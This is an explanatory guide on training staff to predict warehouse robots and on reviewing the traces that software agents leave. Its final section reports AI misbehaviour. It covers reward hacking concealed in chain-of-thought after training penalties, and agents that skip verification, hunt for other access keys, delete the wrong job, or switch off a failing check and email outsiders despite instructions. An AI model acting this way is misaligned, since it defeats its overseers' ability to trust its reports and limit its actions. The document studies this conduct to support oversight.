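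Clips 3 and 4 belong together because they differ only in where the dummy stands. A trainee who sees both can tell that the dummy's position changed the robot's response. A trainee who sees only clip 4 might conclude that the robot ignores people altogether.

The trainer pauses each clip before the outcome and asks what the robot will do and why. A trainee who is wrong watches the rest of the clip, sees a simpler one on the same point and then tries a new scene. At two minutes a clip, the basic set takes about 15 minutes, and the trainer needs the spare clips only for points people get wrong. Entries marked "wrong" in the surprise log show which beliefs to add to the set. Nobody has tested this set, so the trainer should expect to replace clips that confuse people or that everyone predicts correctly.

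### How selected clips distort frequency

Two of the seven clips show failures, so a trainee might conclude that the robot fails more than a quarter of the time. HIGHLIGHTS has the same problem because it selects moments by what is at stake, regardless of how often they happen. Amir and Amir warn that viewers can give single events too much or too little weight, and recommend showing how likely each one is. Clips chosen to show the effect of an update can likewise make a robot that has changed only slightly seem completely different.

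A label can correct this. If the robots stop for plastic wrap on one trip in 2,000 and make 400 trips a day between them, the label for clip 6 could read "one trip in 2,000, or about once every five days here". Staff will find the second figure easier to compare with their own experience. If a behaviour has never happened on site, the label should give the number of trips on record, because "not seen in 6,000 trips" is more accurate than "never".

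Clip 7 needs a different kind of label, one stating that the robot cannot stop in time whenever someone steps out from between those racks at that distance. People may seldom do this, but "one trip in 10,000" would make the danger sound negligible to someone about to step out.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarised how several robots work together by showing the three most common plans from 100 simulated runs and how often each occurred. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with this summary, against 3.1 with separate diagrams for each robot. The separate diagrams also gave probabilities, so the gain probably came from showing how the robots' tasks fitted together. Each robot's most likely sequence of tasks may not combine with the others into the team's most likely plan.

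### From grid worlds to the warehouse floor

Almost all of this evidence comes from games and simulated boards. Even the simulated warehouse in which Boggess and colleagues tested their software is a grid of squares. In the machine teaching studies, learners knew which features affected the machine's score, saw the whole board from above and watched a machine that always took its best path. A worker in an aisle sees the robot from standing height, may not know what its sensors can detect, and has to steer a cart at the same time.

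The logic of ruling out wrong beliefs does not depend on the games being played on squares, but the 43 per cent fall in wrong predictions is not a reliable estimate of the benefit in a workplace. The loop helped most in the harder game, so it might suit real work. However, it taught people how a machine makes trade-offs, and many surprises on the floor have other causes, such as a dirty sensor or an operator's command.

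A trainer can at least make the clips more like real work by filming at a worker's eye level, with the usual noise and clutter. After the clips, a few trainees can watch the scenes from clips 3 and 4 restaged in a closed aisle, with a dummy and the real robot, and predict each outcome before it happens. If their predictions were right on screen but are wrong in the aisle, the clips probably left out something they needed to see.

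## Testing whether staff can predict the machine, and retesting after updates

A trainee who has watched all seven clips may remember what happened in each one without having learned the rules behind them, so a trainer has to test whether she can predict the robot in scenes she has never seen. People judge their own understanding badly, so the trainer can't rely on asking her whether she understands the robot, though that would be quicker.

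### Why people overrate what they understand

In psychology, the *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about how each worked, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

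*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. An operator who can restart a robot in ten seconds may feel that she understands it, even if she has no idea why it stopped.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using AI. Forty participants worked with a moderator present and 107 worked alone online. The program they studied estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment, and colours showed how much each detail, such as credit history, had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants explored examples, wrote an account of how the program worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

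| Average | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after exploring | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Rating after writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Rating after the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Rating after seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct predictions out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers, so participants had learned something, but much less than they thought. The moderated group lowered their ratings after writing an account, which they spent more time on than the online group did. The online group hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. A trainer who sets a test without going through the answers may therefore leave staff as overconfident as before.

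The participants had spent only minutes with the program, and people who work beside a robot every day might judge their own understanding more accurately. But experience can also make people complacent. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because she believes she already knows how it "thinks".

A drop in a worker's self-rating is also a poor measure of her knowledge. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes people's illusion of understanding. A worker who had just struggled to explain how a zip works might rate her understanding of the robot lower, but the lower rating would not show which of her beliefs about the robot were wrong.

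Understanding a machine better may not lead to better decisions. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Some had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest had watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. A test for warehouse staff should therefore cover what they would do as well as what they expect the robot to do.

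### A prediction test

The test below combines methods from several studies. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

1. The trainer picks about 20 scenes that the trainee has not seen. They follow the same rules as the training clips but differ in place, load and camera angle.
2. Some scenes show the robot failing or reacting too late, and the trainer does not say which.
3. The trainer pauses each scene before the outcome. The trainee says what the robot will do, what she would do and how sure she is, from 0 to 100 per cent.
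4. The trainer scores the answers, counting dangerous mistakes more heavily.
5. The trainer goes through the answers with her and corrects mistakes as in closed-loop teaching.
6. She takes a second test with new scenes about a month later.

If a trainee is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers, about nine should be right. Ten answers are too few to judge precisely how well her confidence matches her accuracy, but they can reveal mistakes she was sure about. The trainer should correct those first, because a worker who is sure of a wrong prediction may step in front of the robot, while an unsure worker will probably wait. Chromik and colleagues' online participants were more confident in their predictions than the moderated group, but less accurate.

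Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built this into a game. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a program's advice when it was right, lost 16 cents for accepting it when it was wrong, and got nothing for rejecting it. One loss cancelled four gains, so accepting paid off only if the advice was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

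In the warehouse, the trainer might give 1 penalty point for a needless wait and 20 for an unsafe pass. Suppose it is safe to pass in half of the 20 scenes, and two trainees each get 18 right. One waited twice when she could have gone, and has 2 penalty points. The other went twice when the robot was about to move, and has 40. A third trainee who answered "wait" every time would have only 10 points without having predicted anything. The trainer should therefore set both a minimum number of correct answers and a maximum number of penalty points.

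Staff should also estimate how often the machine does certain things. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study that rewarded people for predicting how accurate an AI would be in rounds of 12 trivia questions. A trainer could ask how many of the next 100 trips will include a stop for an obstacle. An answer that is far too high would suggest that the selected clips had distorted the trainee's sense of how often such stops happen.

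The second test matters because mental models fade. Narayan retested people on what they had learned about simulated robots, but only a day or so later, which is too soon to show what staff will remember after a holiday. A month between tests is a practical starting point, and the employer can shorten the gap if scores fall sharply.

### What 18 out of 20 shows

A trainee who gets 18 scenes out of 20 right has scored 90 per cent, but she might have done better or worse on a different 20. If the trainer drew the scenes at random from a large stock, the usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent interval. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

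(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the score (0.9), *n* is the number of scenes (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent, so the trainee might get almost all the scenes in the stock right, or miss three in ten.

A pass mark of 18 therefore lets some weak trainees through. Someone who would get 80 per cent of the stock right has about a one in five chance of scoring 18 or more. Someone who would get 95 per cent right still has about an 8 per cent chance of failing.

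A trainee with a perfect score may still make mistakes in predicting the machine. If her true error rate is *e*, her chance of making no mistakes in *n* scenes is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As with the worker's 300 trouble-free passes, setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *e* gives the highest plausible error rate, which statisticians call a one-sided 95 per cent bound.

| Scenes, all answered correctly | Highest plausible error rate |
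|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row matters most for safety. If only two of the 20 scenes are dangerous, a trainee can miss both and still score 18. Even if she gets both right, she might be wrong about most other dangerous scenes.

A test that includes scenes in proportion to how often they happen will probably miss the rare, dangerous ones. If a robot behaves dangerously on one trip in 2,000, a random sample of 20 trips has a 1 per cent chance of including one of those trips. The trainer has to include dangerous scenes more often than staff would normally meet them, and score them separately, because in a combined score good results on routine scenes would hide a poor result on the dangerous ones.

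Testing many people helps only a little. If 30 workers all predict the same dangerous scene correctly, as many as one in ten similar workers might still get it wrong. The result also doesn't show whether workers can predict a different danger, such as a robot reversing out of a bay.

Few employers will test each person on 299 dangerous scenes. They can give a shorter test, require a correct answer on every dangerous scene in it, and retrain anyone who misses one. But even a perfect score doesn't justify removing a barrier or raising the robot's speed.

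### Errors that people can learn to expect

How well staff can predict a machine also depends on how the machine fails. In the game by Bansal and colleagues, a program called Marvin advised players whether objects on a production line were defective. Players could not judge the objects themselves, but they could accept Marvin's advice or press a button to get the right answer without earning anything. To score well, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

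One player learned in stages that Marvin was wrong about small circles. She first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned about the blue ones, made a mistake on another red one, and finally realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. A trainer should therefore test several versions of each failure. A worker who knows that the robot misses low grey boxes may not expect it to miss low brown ones.

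The researchers varied the pattern of errors, with 25 people playing each version:

- People scored better when one description covered all the errors, such as "red squares", than when they needed two, such as "red squares and small circles".
- Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.
- When Marvin was wrong only about objects that fitted the pattern, players improved with practice, even if it was sometimes right about those objects too.
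- When Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of objects that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of the others, players barely improved. Only about half made the best choice, even late in the game.

The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who were not trying, so the results probably make learning look easier than it is. Players also found out immediately whether each choice was right, whereas warehouse staff often don't. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors, so there is little other evidence to compare with these results.

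Still, the results give buyers a reason to ask how a robot fails as well as how often. If two robots fail equally often, staff will find it easier to work with one that misses only objects below 20 centimetres than with one whose misses follow no visible pattern. Training cannot teach staff to predict errors that look random, so the second robot needs a better sensor, a lower speed or a physical barrier.

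### How a better version can make a team worse

Staff who have learned when a machine fails can lose that advantage when the supplier updates it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied updates that improve a program's accuracy but conflict with what its users have learned. Such an update can lower the performance of the person and program together. The researchers measure the conflict with a *compatibility score*:

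compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the new one in 90:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The score is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. The new version corrects 18 old errors but makes 8 new ones, all in cases where users had learned to rely on the machine.

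The payments in the Marvin game show how much those eight cases can matter. A player who knew the old version perfectly would accept its advice in the 80 cases where it was right and earn 320 cents. If she kept the same habits after the update, she would earn 288 cents from the 72 cases that were still right and lose 128 cents on the eight that were now wrong. She would also reject the advice in the 18 cases that the update had fixed. Her total would fall by half, to 160 cents, although the program had improved. If she learned the new pattern, she could earn 360 cents.

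A version that was right in only 85 cases but kept all of the old 80 would leave her at 320 cents from the start. In tests on three high-stakes tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed a method that penalises new errors during training. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that more compatible updates tend to improve accuracy less. He also notes that people in Bansal and colleagues' research eventually regained their earlier performance, but that mistakes could do serious harm in the meantime.

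The score counts all new errors equally, whether the robot delivers a rack to the wrong bay or fails to stop for someone kneeling. This is a weakness for anyone working beside a robot, so somebody has to look at the eight cases individually.

It also misses changes in behaviour that are not errors. Suppose an update makes the robot wait two seconds after its path clears, instead of five. The maker may count both waits as correct, which would give a perfect score of 1. But a worker who relied on the five seconds to bring a second cart through would now find the robot moving towards her. For staff, the comparison should therefore also cover what the robot does and when.

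### An update routine

Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even experts cannot say why a new version responds differently to the same input. Explaining the new version alone doesn't solve this, because the explanation leaves out what has changed. Staff can cope without knowing why a robot's behaviour has changed, but they need to know how it has changed. Workers in Amazon's warehouses asked for training when a robot's behaviour changed. An employer can prepare staff for such changes in four steps.

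Before an update is installed, the supplier runs the old and new versions through the same scenes, including every scene from the prediction test and every relevant entry in the surprise log. The supplier lists each difference in what the robot does, where it goes and how long it waits. If the supplier cannot do this, a technician can repeat the main trials in a closed aisle.

Hatherley suggests *update cards* that tell users about changes in performance, limits and likely errors. He doubts that such general information would help much with particular decisions, and warns that it could overload people. A card for co-workers should therefore describe changes they can see, for example, "From Monday, robots move off two seconds after their path clears. Until now they waited five." Technicians and investigators can have a longer version. The card should also include anything the machine can do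 without a command, even if the maker expects nobody to notice it, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

The trainer shows staff the scenes where the old and new versions differ most. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people who saw such scenes correctly judged 72.7 per cent of the updates that made the program worse. Those who saw the board they had just been working on correctly judged only 42 per cent, although the researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

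When an update had improved the program, people who saw the familiar board were better at recognising the improvement there, with 89.8 per cent right against 77.7 per cent. Trainers can use scenes with the largest differences to warn staff about new dangers, and scenes from their own aisle to show them what will change in their daily work.

A short retest after an update might have eight scenes in which the robot's behaviour has changed and four in which it hasn't. If a worker answers a changed scene with what the old version would have done, she is still relying on her knowledge of that version. The unchanged scenes show whether she now wrongly expects everything to be different. She needs to answer correctly on every dangerous change before she works near the robot without supervision.

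Everyone affected should take the test, including people who are good with technology. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the size of the gap between people's beliefs and an AI's feedback significantly predicted whether they revised those beliefs, but their knowledge of AI and general tendency to trust automation did not. The study did not involve robots, but it gives managers no reason to excuse the most technical staff.

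People may also want to try the new version themselves. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes users who tested an AI partner on obvious moves to learn how competent it was and recommends giving people chances to experiment when little is at stake. A closed aisle would work for this, provided the technician sets up some of the scenes where the machine's behaviour has changed, because the old and new versions may look the same on easy scenes.

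The days after an update are the riskiest, so the robots should run more slowly until staff have passed the retest. If a safety fix cannot wait for the retest, the employer can install it at once and keep people out of the affected aisles. The employer should also record which version each worker last passed on, because someone who returns from a month's leave may have missed two updates.

Updating all the robots in one area together is safer. Mixed software versions surprised the Boeing 737-300 pilots, and workers can't be expected to remember which of two identical-looking robots waits for two seconds. Hatherley describes a similar problem between sites. If two hospitals each retrain their copy of a system on local data, the copies can give different answers to the same case. Agency staff who move between the hospitals would then need a test at each one.

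Some machines learn continuously and have no clear update day. Hatherley considers update cards impractical for a system that changes every other day, and retesting staff that often would be harder still. An employer can ask the supplier to release changes in batches every few months. The contract can also give the employer the right to delay a release or return to the previous version if too many staff fail the retest.

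## Watching software agents through their records

A *software agent* is a program that works towards a goal by running commands, editing files and using other programs. Workers cannot watch it as they would watch a robot in an aisle, but it leaves a *trace*, a step-by-step record of what it did. They can search and reread a trace and compare it with the files, which they cannot do with a robot's movements. However, a trace may be hundreds of steps long, and the agent itself writes part of it.

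### What a trace contains

Most software agents work in a loop. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that write code. A language model receives the task and responds with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a test. The software around the model carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and sends back the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

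Suppose the invented warehouse keeps its robot fault records in two lists, and a supervisor asks an agent to merge them overnight. The agent should remove duplicates, leave the old lists unchanged and contact nobody. Its trace would contain five kinds of evidence, ranked here by how directly they show what happened:

| Rank | Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File changes | 12,500 entries in the old lists, 12,150 in the new one | Actions that change no file, such as sending a message |
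| 2 | Commands | Delete entries with the same robot and date | Whether the command worked |
| 3 | Tool results | "350 entries deleted" | Whether they were the right entries |
| 4 | Written reasoning | "These look like duplicates" | Whether this is what led to the deletion |
| 5 | The agent's summary | "Merged the lists and removed 300 duplicates" | Whether it is true |

A reviewer can compare copies of the files from before and after the run, which shows the changes without relying on the agent. Tool results rank below commands because they are only as reliable as the tool. If the agent wrote the tests itself, "all tests passed" may mean very little. When an action leaves no file behind, such as sending an email, the command and its result are the best evidence in the trace.

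The record may also be incomplete. Robbes and colleagues warn that agents leave only partial traces in shared code repositories, and some agents have a setting that controls whether their changes carry the agent's name. Other settings list what an agent may do without asking, so a reviewer should read those before opening the trace.

Even a complete trace shows only what an agent did, not why it chose to do it. Zhuo and Liu (2026) note this limit in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, a study of 408 runs in which an agent explored unfamiliar code. They describe two ways to misread a trace. One is to only count tool calls, which reveals little about how the agent works. The other is to find a motive behind every step, a method that can explain any behaviour. Staff who watch robots also make the second mistake, for instance when they credit a robot arm with a concern for safety.

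### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 per cent of their sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced people about 9 per cent. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

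Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action before the agent takes it and can refuse it then, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users may have learned to judge when the agent needs them, much as the airport cleaners learned when to take over from a robot.

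The figures also fit less flattering explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Everyone starts with manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

The people who keep using an agent may also differ from those who stop. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 15 of the first group and 20 of the second are still using it after 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically has risen from 20 to 43 per cent, although nobody has changed their habits. The published averages cannot rule this out.

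Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

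Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. How often people step in evidently depends on the agent and the work as well as on their skill. To measure learned judgement separately, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, give them comparable tasks and plant mistakes for them to find. This study counted interruptions but not the mistakes users missed, so it is good evidence that habits differ but only weak evidence that experienced users supervise better.

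A manager therefore shouldn't treat automatic approval as a sign of either skill or carelessness. A new employee may copy a senior colleague's settings without having learned what to watch for. That risk may be greater outside programming, where people often can't test an agent's work by running it.

### Approval fatigue

Asking for permission at every step is less safe than it sounds, because people get used to agreeing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates do not prove that anyone was careless, because most prompts probably concerned harmless commands that a careful person would also accept.

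An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and approved its actions as usual. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it.

According to Hyrax, a company whose blog relays more of Anthropic's results, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Part of that fall may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But even if careful employees refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands they saw after 50 prompts.

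Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. This suggests that people read a plan more closely than the fiftieth approval prompt, although they may just find it easy to ask for a better plan. An employer could therefore ask staff to approve the plan and the few actions that nobody can undo, and let routine steps go ahead.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second program checks the agent's actions. It would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In earlier tests by Anthropic, which sells the product, the checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

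In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, so they should ask whether the instruction covered the action. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

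### Visual traces compared with ordinary logs

People who do not check each step beforehand need a good way to check afterwards. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 people who had used coding agents for more than a year: eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers. Most reviewed the work after the agent had finished, though some watched its steps on risky or unclear tasks.

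They doubted the agents' summaries, which often described actions without evidence that the agents had carried them out. They also complained that agents reported errors but rarely explained the causes. A log might show that a command had failed but not which earlier step had caused it to fail.

The researchers then built VibeTrace, a program that draws a trace as a flow diagram. Each step has a symbol for its type, with larger symbols for longer steps and red for failed ones. Clicking a step opens the full record. Users can also return to an earlier step, give a correction and let the agent continue from there, which keeps the good work done before that point.

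To compare the diagrams with ordinary logs, Yan and colleagues took parts of 10 real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each. Each question was about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered all 10 questions, using a diagram for five and a text log for the other five. The logs came from OpenCode, the coding agent that VibeTrace is built on. Yan and colleagues swapped the formats for half the participants so that easy questions would not favour either one.

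| | Diagram | Text log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| Average time per question | 44.0 seconds | 99.7 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. Each person answered five questions in each format. With the diagram, they got about one more right on average and took less than half the time.

The test was easier than real reviewing in that each question told participants what to look for, whereas a supervisor reviewing a finished run does not know whether it contains a mistake. The participants were young, averaging 24, and the researchers designed both the diagram and the questions. They did not compare the diagram with the agent's summary, so the experiment does not show how much people miss by reading only the summary.

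Red symbols also draw attention to commands that failed, but the most harmful step in a run may be one that worked. If an agent deletes the wrong records, the step will look normal.

Eight experienced users later tried VibeTrace on longer tasks. They usually started from the conversation with the agent, used the overview to find a relevant part and then opened its details, rather than reading the whole trace. One man had asked an agent to compare two designs and present the results as a web page. He opened three failed steps, shown in red. The first failed because of a search service's limit on requests, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two failed because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it could not save its work and never finished the page. He learned this from the summary at the end of the run, but only after looking at the failed steps himself.

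### Why stated reasons may not match the real ones

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*, or CoT. It seems to answer Wiener's question, "Why is it doing that?", and is often informative. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a program given another model's reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks far better than one given only the model's actions and outputs.

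A model's written reasoning may not give the real cause of its actions, and training can make the stated reason differ from the real one. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning earns points for passing a test, and can pass it by copying the expected answer into its program, a shortcut that researchers call reward hacking. If the scoring program also checks the model's reasoning and deducts points for any mention of a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

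*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a similar run where the scoring program had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

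This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. Other training may have less effect, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier experiments gave inconsistent results. But *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic and warns that a model's misleading reasoning may cause people to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent error.

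Almost two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end of Google's run, so the reasoning is worth reading. If an agent writes that it will skip a failing check, a reviewer should look at that step at once, but she still has to check what the agent did when its reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

Anthropic designed its checker so that it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own messages, which could talk it into approving something. When the engineers added the agent's messages and the tool results, the checker did worse on cases in which Claude had overreached. They think this was partly because a shorter record is easier to read. A human reviewer can copy the method by deciding whether the instructions allowed a command before she reads the agent's explanation.

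### Reviewing a long run

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to follow live. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and nobody can be expected to watch an agent that works all night.

The procedure below is for reviewing such a run afterwards. It draws on the studies in this section, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Before the run, the supervisor writes down what the agent should produce, what it must not touch and how she will check the result. Afterwards, she checks:

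1. the outcomes
2. every action that nobody can undo
3. departures from the plan
4. a random sample of the remaining steps

Suppose the overnight merge of the fault lists took 400 steps.

The supervisor checks the outcome by counting the entries herself. The old lists had 7,400 and 5,100 entries, or 12,500 in total, and the new list has 12,150. The agent's summary accounts for only 300 of the 350 missing entries, as duplicates, so she knows to look for the other 50 before she has opened the trace. She also looks up a few faults she remembers, because the details can be wrong even when the count is right.

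An agent's changes can pass every automatic test and still be rejected by human reviewers. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run on one of Google's code projects. The agent ran all 16,892 of the project's tests and proposed six improvements across 32 files. Human reviewers accepted two and rejected four.

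**Irreversible actions.** She searches the commands for anything that deletes, overwrites, sends, pays, publishes or changes permissions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, which would be about three in a run of 400 steps, but she treats this as a rough guide because the rate varies with the task. Her search covers more than irreversible actions and finds six steps. She reads each one along with the steps just before and after it.

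One command deleted entries that shared a robot and date, so it treated different faults on the same day as duplicates. This accounts for the 50 missing entries. The agent left the old lists unchanged, as instructed, so she can restore them. In another step, the agent emailed the robot supplier to ask about fault codes, although she had told it to contact nobody. She can't unsend the email, but she can ring the supplier before anyone acts on it.

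**Departures from the plan.** She lists the files and systems the agent used and the checks it ran, and compares them with what she wrote down beforehand. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, offer some questions to ask at this stage. They analysed 91 instruction files that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. Among other things, the engineers wanted the coding agent to stay on the task, check its work before finishing and ask when unsure.

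Fourteen steps depart from her plan. Twelve are harmless, such as opening a manual to look up a code. In the other two, a check that compared entry counts failed, and the agent reran the merge with the check switched off. Anthropic lists a similar real case in which an agent retried a failed command with an option that skipped verification. Other cases on its list would also turn up at this stage or the one before. One agent that could not log in searched for other access keys, which might have been meant for a different task. A user told another agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

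She also reads any actions that a safety checker blocked. These did no damage, but they show where the agent tried to go further than it should have, and it may have later found another way to do the same thing.

**A random sample.** The first three checks find only the kinds of problem she thought to look for, so she uses a random number generator to pick 30 of the remaining 380 steps and reads each one closely. If she chose steps that looked interesting, she would mostly find those same kinds of problem.

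If all 30 are fine, as many as about 35 of the 380 steps could still contain a problem, by the same reasoning as for test scores. If only one step is bad, the sample has an 8 per cent chance of including it. The sample is therefore good for finding behaviour that recurs throughout a run but would probably miss a single disastrous step, so she reads every irreversible action separately. If the sample reveals a problem, she searches the whole trace for similar steps.

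She has now read 50 of the 400 steps closely. At a minute each, that took 50 minutes, while reading the whole trace would have taken almost seven hours. If the outcomes had been badly wrong, she might have saved time by discarding the new list and starting again. She would still have needed to check the irreversible actions, because discarding the list does not recall the email.

The warehouse supervisor should also use what she found to guide the next run. Weale and colleagues first ran their agent for two hours without the team's guidelines. The agent ran only 216 of the tests and changed a public data format, despite instructions to leave the public interface alone. They then put the guidelines into files the agent could read, and it followed the team's conventions in the overnight run. The supervisor could add to her agent's instructions that two faults on the same day are separate entries,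 and that the agent must stop and ask if a check fails.

The agent's behaviour also belongs in the surprise log, where other staff can learn from it. A trainer can use the trace as they would the robot clips, stopping just before the failed check and asking what the agent will do next. Staff who answer "stop and report it" will learn that it may not, which they need to know before they leave an agent running overnight. The trainer will need new traces after each model update, because the new version may handle a failed check differently.
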